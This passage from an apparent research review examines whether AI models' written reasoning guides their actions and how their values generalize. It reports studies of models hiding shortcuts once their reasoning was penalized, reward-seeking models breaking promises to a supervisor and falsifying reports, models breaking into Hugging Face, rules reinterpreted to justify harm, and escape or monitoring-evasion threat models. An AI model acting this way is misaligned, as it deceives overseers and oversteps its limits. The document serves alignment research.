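Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for when four open-weight reasoning models settle on refusing or complying with a request. They gave the models thousands of harmful and harmless requests and trained a probe on the internal activity at the first token of the reasoning. Given one response that would end in refusal and one that would end in compliance, the probe distinguished them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself barely predicted the outcome, so the information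 was in the model's internal activity before any visible argument.

To check whether the model often overturned an early leaning as it reasoned, Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after the first 20% and had the model produce several final answers from that point. The answers usually agreed, so the outcome was largely settled before the remaining 80% of the reasoning. They also looked at passages where the reasoning seemed to switch between arguing for refusal and arguing for compliance. In about 74% of these passages, the outcome was already practically certain.

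Turning the reasoning on or off left the usual decision the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where the decision did change, reasoning made three of the four models more willing to help with both harmful and harmless requests, and made the fourth refuse more of both, so none of them got better overall. Existing methods for improving safety reasoning mostly made models refuse more, without making them deliberate more.

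As Ri and colleagues acknowledge, an early decision is not a fault if the request is easy. A model asked for a bread recipe should give it without moral reflection. The study also covers only the choice between refusing and complying, in fairly small models. Reasoning might affect the decision more in a long task with conflicting duties. But for ordinary requests, the study is good evidence that much of the safety reasoning comes after the decision and has little effect on it.

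Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. The models that Baines and colleagues trained on a charter sometimes quoted it and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one in an addition when it had not. A model can learn what a good explanation looks like without learning to act on it.

Training can also widen the gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Less open discussion therefore did not mean fewer shortcuts, and Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

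Rewarding good moral reasoning is risky because a model scored on the reasons it writes can improve its score by writing better reasons without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's advice data carry less of this risk, since they demonstrate good answers with extended thinking off and don't penalize private reasoning. Even so, a model that learns to give users admirable explanations could start writing similar ones in private, which would make its reasoning less useful to a monitor.

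### How far moral reasons resemble arithmetic steps

Reasons could improve behaviour in two ways. During training, they can affect which value the model learns, by ruling out explanations that fit the behaviour but not the stated reasons. Anthropic's results support this. During use, writing out reasons could help the model reach a decision it would not have reached otherwise, but the findings of Ri and colleagues count against this, at least for simple requests. These results are compatible, because training on reasons could change a model's immediate reaction to a situation even if the reasons it writes afterwards add nothing.

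The comparison with scratchpads is weaker when the model is in use. A short program can check every entry of a parity tally, and the last entry is the answer. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that scratchpads expose more of a model's work to outside checking but don't by themselves ensure that one step follows from another. That check is easy to add for arithmetic. With moral reasoning, a model could write that using the affair would violate Kyle's privacy, which is true, and then send the threatening email. Checking each sentence could miss the fault, which is that the action doesn't follow from the reasoning.

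Steps in moral reasoning are also seldom local. Whether a sentence in a report deceives the client may depend on an email from last week, what the client already knows, and whether a footnote corrects it. In this respect, moral reasoning is more like River Crossing than Block World. Writing out the steps doesn't make the decision easier if each step still requires a judgement about the whole situation.

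Researchers can test whether a model's stated reason affects its behaviour by changing the reason. Suppose a model writes "the client will rely on this report" and then reports its failed tests. The researchers could replace that sentence with "this report is a prop for a play" and let the model continue from there. If such edits never change what the model does, the stated reason was probably not guiding its action.

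The inductive scratchpad suggests a way to make a model's actions depend more on its written reasons. The scratchpad works because the model can see only the question and its latest state. A developer could have a model write down the morally relevant facts, such as who will rely on a report, what they will believe after reading it, and whether that belief is true. A fresh copy of the model would then choose the action from this summary alone, without seeing the user's flattery, the format of the request or the name of the assistant. A person could also compare the summary with the original situation.

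This would move most of the difficulty into writing the summary, because someone still has to decide which facts to include. The model that writes it receives all the irrelevant context and may have the same biases as before. An agent that summarizes forty failed tests as "minor issues" could then tell the client there were minor issues, and its report would be consistent with its written reasons.

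## Why a general value may still be the wrong one

A trained value could generalize as widely as an algorithm for adding numbers of any length, holding in chats, in long tasks and under any name the model is given, and still be one the developer never wanted. There is little such worry with addition, because a calculator can confirm that the network's answers are right.

No finite set of sums fully determines addition. A function that adds correctly below a million and returns 5 above it fits every smaller example. But everyone agrees that "plus" doesn't mean that function, so a single wrong answer is enough to show that a network has learned the wrong one. Approved behaviour, however, can fit several values that a sensible person might intend. Suppose a model has told users the truth, kept its promises and refused to help with a scam. It might have learned never to leave anyone with a false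 belief, to do whatever leaves people best off, or to do what the people in charge would approve of. If a dying man asks how his son is doing, and the son has just been arrested, a model with the first value would tell him. A model with the second might not, and a model with the third would do whatever its developer preferred. All three values apply across chat formats and topics, and there is no equivalent of a calculator for checking which one the model should have learned.

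### How many values become one

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent might replace many values with a few simpler, broader ones that cover them. Ngo compares this to scientific progress, such as when evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals reproduce. The closest thing he could find in neural networks was grokking, so he uses the phrase "grokking values".

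Ngo points out a gap in the comparison with science. A scientist who simplifies a theory still has to match the data, but an agent that simplifies its values has only its existing values to match. Ngo calls the wish to preserve those values conservatism, and how much of it to give up for simplicity depends on the agent.

Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare, which covers many of those intuitions. Their theory gives clear answers where ordinary morality is vague, but some of those answers are hard to accept. Someone who valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only when it does good, and start lying whenever a lie would do more good. If a model's values changed in the same way, a developer who wanted it to be honest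 would have failed, even though its new value was simple, general, and responsive only to things that matter morally.

For AI systems, Ngo sketches several ways this could go:

| Values learned early in training | What they might become |
|---|---|
| Human morality, coordinating with other AIs | Benevolence towards other agents |
| Obedience, human morality | Doing what people would have wanted in an idealized setting |
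| Curiosity, gaining access to tools, stockpiling resources | Gaining power over the world |
| Forming emotional connections with people, appearing trustworthy | Gaining influence over people |
| Obedience, appearing trustworthy | Getting high reward |

Ngo counts two of his examples as helpful, presumably the first two. Obedience appears in a helpful row and a harmful one, so a developer who knew that a model had learned obedience still couldn't predict what its values would simplify to.

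The change could also come late. Ngo suggests that new kinds of input might trigger it, just as a politician might promise to govern well but only think seriously about how to use power after winning. Tests run before then would find good values because the model would really have them. Training on reasons might add to the pressure. If developers reward a model for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, Ngo thinks the model may come to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

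He doubts that the process would go to the extreme some writers on AI risk have imagined, where an AI cares only about making some microscopic shape. The AI's earlier values would count against such a change. Simplicity also depends on the concepts a model already uses to understand the world, so "human flourishing" might not be much more complicated for it than "power".

Ngo agrees that this is very speculative, and the comments under his post contain two good objections. One commenter points out that people systematize their values by doing moral philosophy, which has little to do with how anyone trains a network. The other objection is that an agent that cares about three things has no reason to replace them with a fourth that summarizes them. It could use the summary as a quick approximation and keep checking it against the original three. Ngo replies that separate values don't settle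 what counts as lying or what to do when two of them conflict, and that a capable mind will try to repair the parts of its thinking that don't make sense.

The other commenter suggests that a mind could make the repair by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, rule X beats rule Y". With practice, chess experts' rules become more specific and gain exceptions, and moral skill might develop similarly. The result would look more like the bag of heuristics than column addition, but it might still be good morality.

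If Ngo is right that hard cases of lying have no settled answer beforehand, the comparison with addition has a more basic problem than the lack of a calculator to check answers. The sum of two numbers is fixed before a network learns anything, but how an agent generalizes its values may partly determine the right answer, at least from its own point of view. The developer would then have only their own values to check the agent against.

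### Values that narrow, and values that stay separate

Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower. Suppose an AI values acquiring resources and is then fine-tuned in a setting where money is the only resource. Valuing only money would earn the same reward, and if that is simpler to represent, the broader value may fade. People do something similar when they start out wanting to do good in general and gradually come to care about one cause. General honesty could likewise narrow to honesty in chats if the last stage of training consisted only of chats. Small networks do lose a general algorithm for addition in this way when they continue training on too few pairs of numbers.

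Concretization could also be useful because it might remove a hidden goal. A model that behaves well only to protect such a goal can earn the same reward as a model with good values. If the hidden goal hardly ever affects what the model does, dropping it makes the model simpler. Ngo suggested that training might prune such a goal as an unused circuit, but he had no example of this happening.

According to shard theory, which some alignment researchers hold, a trained agent has many separate motivations, called shards, and need not have a single set of values. Each shard becomes active in certain contexts, and the agent's goals result from something like a negotiation between shards. Early habits matter a great deal on this view because they affect what the agent experiences later. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game found that it could score points by going round in circles. The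 points reinforced the circling, so the boat rarely reached the finish line, and training had little chance to reinforce finishing.

Much of the evidence from language models fits this picture. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often under its own name, and the models with a hidden trigger phrase misbehaved almost only when the phrase appeared. Asking which situations activate honesty in models like these, and what outweighs it in those situations, may be more useful than asking whether they have "learned honesty".

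Ngo is sympathetic to shard theory but doesn't find it reassuring. Negotiations between shards can end with a coalition that leaves some of them with almost no power, which is how he would describe the honest person who becomes a utilitarian. So values that depend on context today could still merge later.

Neither side has much direct evidence. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can shift behaviour on many topics at once, which a strict version of shard theory would not lead us to expect. But it doesn't show a model reinterpreting its old values as cases of a new one, the process Ngo's theory describes.

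### Doing what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning agents have learned general goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right, which worked on every training level. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences in over 250 new environments because, they say, the field lacks a principled way to predict such outcomes from an agent's training history.

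For language models, one candidate is easy to state in advance: "do what the grader rewards", where the grader is whatever scores the model's outputs. This is not a general value, because whether something is being scored has no moral relevance, but it applies to as wide a range of tasks as any value could. A single new kind of training situation can rule out a context-bound rule such as "be honest only in chats", but none can rule out "do what the grader rewards", because training reinforces exactly what the grader scores highly. More varied data help only where the model wrongly predicts what the grader will reward, and then they mostly teach it to predict better.

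*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) separates this reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model does something unintended that scores well. The boat that went round in circles hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model might consider writing the expected test answers into its program, then decide against it because a grader would probably notice. That model seeks reward without hacking it, and its code looks the same as an honest model's.

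To distinguish the two kinds of model, researchers need cases where the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such cases by changing what models believed about their graders:

1. The researchers describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to one style of Python code, such as building lists in a single compact expression, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second description swaps the two preferences.
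2. A language model turns each description into thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, transcripts and news articles. The documents describe what each party prefers and are not meant to show AI models acting on it, so the trained model can't simply imitate them.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses the compact style.

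The measure is a difference between two rates,

*R*(grader prefers *f*, user prefers the opposite) − *R*(grader prefers the opposite, user prefers *f*),

where *R* is how often the code has the feature *f*. If one copy uses the compact style 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and a model that sided with users would have a negative one.

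The conflict between the parties is essential. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs about only one party at a time, and the models assumed that the other parties agreed with it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required the compact style, and concluded that the leadership must support European law. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well either, because models can recognise that as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

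To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each copy had learned to please.

They then applied it to copies of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

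The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then turns out to need the tool to finish its task. Some copies of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
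|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw the documents, so learning that the grader wanted finished tasks made little difference. It became honest when it believed honesty scored well. A developer who saw only the 9% rate would have thought the model had learned to keep promises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

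Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests also increased the effect, raising its average gap on the compact style from 33 to 86 points, though Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Højmark and colleagues also cite work at Anthropic that found internal signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 in around 5% of sampled training episodes, including episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. A model must be aware of a grader to try to please it, but awareness alone doesn't prove that the model is trying to do so.

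These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that people used. The trend also varied between evaluations, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one party. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, and measured it mainly in coding.

The first attempt to reproduce the effect in an open model did not find it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or too poor an understanding of its own situation, to become a reward-seeker. The method may also have missed the effect, since it works only if the model both absorbs the new belief and recalls it while programming. Even in the original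 study, models seldom recalled the implanted facts on some tasks.

If the measurement worked, reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't always produce reward-seekers, and Meinke's statement two days later that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking is too broad. His main example is an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had rewarded break-ins during training, so Meinke infers that the models worked out that a break-in would raise their score. That is plausible, but a model trying only to finish its task might have done the same.

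### Which traits reinforcement learning selects

Whether a model becomes a reward-seeker may depend on how common the trait is at the start and how much reward it brings. To use invented numbers, suppose one response in a thousand involves reasoning about the grader. These responses earn an average reward of 0.6, the rest earn 0.5, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the trait by the ratio of the two rewards, 1.2. After 38 rounds, about half of all responses would involve reasoning about the grader. If the trait brought no extra reward, it would stay at one in a thousand.

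Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The research team, which also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning. So far, most discussion of why traits spread has been qualitative. With measurements, a developer could find the pressure behind a bad trait and change that pressure, instead of penalizing the trait wherever it shows up.

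Diversity is one such pressure, and it may favor reward-seeking. A trick that helps only with web pages gets reinforced only when the task is a web page, while reasoning about the grader can help with every task and so can be reinforced on all of them. *Physics of RL* found in a toy model that reward-seeking always took over if training was varied enough, even when it was rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the variety required by a roughly constant factor. Real training is much messier than this toy model, and an AI that knows little about graders might gain nothing by reasoning about them.

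Still, it complicates the case for varied training. In regression, variety favoured the general method, which was also the right one, but in reinforcement learning it might favour a general method that is wrong. OpenAI's broad gains from training on beneficial traits don't show which kind the model learned, because a model that had become better at guessing what graders like would also score higher on graded evaluations. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish the two. If documents about what the grader rewards changed the trained model's honesty less than the baseline's, the training probably taught it more than how to please graders.

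A bad trait can do less harm if it appears only in some contexts. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) observes that models tend to satisfy automatic graders to the letter, with little thought for the task's purpose, and that this habit seems partly confined to settings with automatic graders. With people, models make at least some effort to work out what the person wants. Some researchers would like to remove general knowledge about graders from models so that the models can't aim at a score. Puria describes a way this could backfire, but doesn't present it as the most likely outcome. The habit might survive because it earns so much reward, but lose its connection to automatic graders and spread to work with people.

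It is unclear what a reward-seeker would do when nothing is grading it. Meinke expects it to misbehave as soon as it predicts that graders are absent, imperfect or easy to fool. Ngo thinks reward is very simple to value during training but has no clear meaning afterwards, much as nobody can say what evolution "would have wanted" for the future of humanity. He therefore expects further systematization to push models towards values that also apply outside training. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that an AI might instead care about reward only in episodes that developers will use for training. Ngo thinks this goal has too many unclear cases to last, such as when developers train several versions of the model on different episodes.

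### Rules, reasons and subrules

A developer who can't check how a model will apply a value in every case can still write down more of what the value means, either by listing rules or by explaining the values behind them. A model that understands why a rule exists might work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. But a long list of rules covers more cases directly, and values may be too vague to constrain a model in an unfamiliar situation.

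Li and colleagues compared the two approaches with the method they had used for the cheese preferences. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third split each rule into many subrules until the spec was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

Both additions reduced harmful behaviour on the agentic dilemmas. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found a failure they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

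| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons therefore helped more than the same amount of extra rules, at least against this failure. That makes sense, because a model has fewer loopholes to exploit if it has also learned what the rule is for. But in these dilemmas, the reasons support following the rules. A harder test would use cases where the reasons seem to justify breaking the rule, as when Ngo's utilitarian lies because they know exactly what honesty is for.

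Li and colleagues connect their experiment to a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec leaned more towards clear rules, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude leans more towards judgement and explained values. If models are good at applying the reasons they are given to new situations, the constitution will cover cases that nobody listed. Explicit rules will do less damage if models are bad at this, and outsiders will find it easier to tell when a model has broken one. OpenAI's revision of October 2026, which organises the Model Spec around five values, moves it closer to Anthropic's approach. The results for the three specs give that move some support, but an experiment with five rules and two Qwen models can't show which whole document is better.

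The choice between rules and reasons also depends on what a model later does with the reasons. A rule such as "never falsify a report" gives a model little to simplify, but by Ngo's account a model could combine a set of explained values into something its developers didn't intend. Anyone who relies on reasons therefore also needs the model to be conservative in Ngo's sense, which means wanting to preserve the values it started with.

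### Whether safe behaviour is enough

A developer may not need to get a model's values exactly right. Carlsmith (2025) argues this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training produces a tangle of strange drives that would be catastrophic in a powerful AI. Carlsmith accepts that current methods may well produce such a tangle, and that strange drives would be a disaster in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, where even small flaws could matter. But he argues that developers don't have to build that kind of AI, because they only need one that follows instructions safely.

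For safety, the motivations that matter most are the ones that make a model reject options for going rogue, such as copying itself to another server or taking control from people. Like a person's refusal to steal, they apply to actions more than to distant outcomes. They have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the model actually meets, but they don't have to resemble human motives or give good answers to every moral question. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Networks classify images differently from people, and odd patterns that wouldn't confuse a person can fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for real use, even on images unlike their training data.

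If Carlsmith is right, much of the problem of extending values becomes less urgent, and a bag of heuristics could be good enough. People who disagree about white lies to the dying mostly agree that an AI should not blackmail an employee or disable its monitoring.

The best reply is that the inputs that matter most are missing from both the training data and the tests, because a developer can't safely give a model a real chance to seize power. The model has to behave well the first time it gets one. Some of the sorting networks were perfect on lists like those in training and still failed on runs of consecutive numbers. An image classifier also can't change its behavior because it is being tested, whereas a reward-seeking model might reject every rogue option for as long as it believes that something is grading it. Its record would then be the same as that of a model with the motivations Carlsmith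 wants.

Carlsmith concedes much of this. His argument offers no extra protection against a model that fakes good behaviour, and he agrees that strange motivations make it harder to predict how a model will behave in new situations. He also mentions the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. A model with a long-term goal and a firm rule against lying may look for the closest thing to lying that the rule allows, such as a report that misleads the reader even though every sentence is true.

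Carlsmith makes the argument mainly for AI systems of intermediate ability, which people could use to help make the next generation safe. The argument is fairly strong for these systems, because developers can still limit what a model can do and can survive some of its mistakes. But for AI systems smarter than people, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep them from seeking power.
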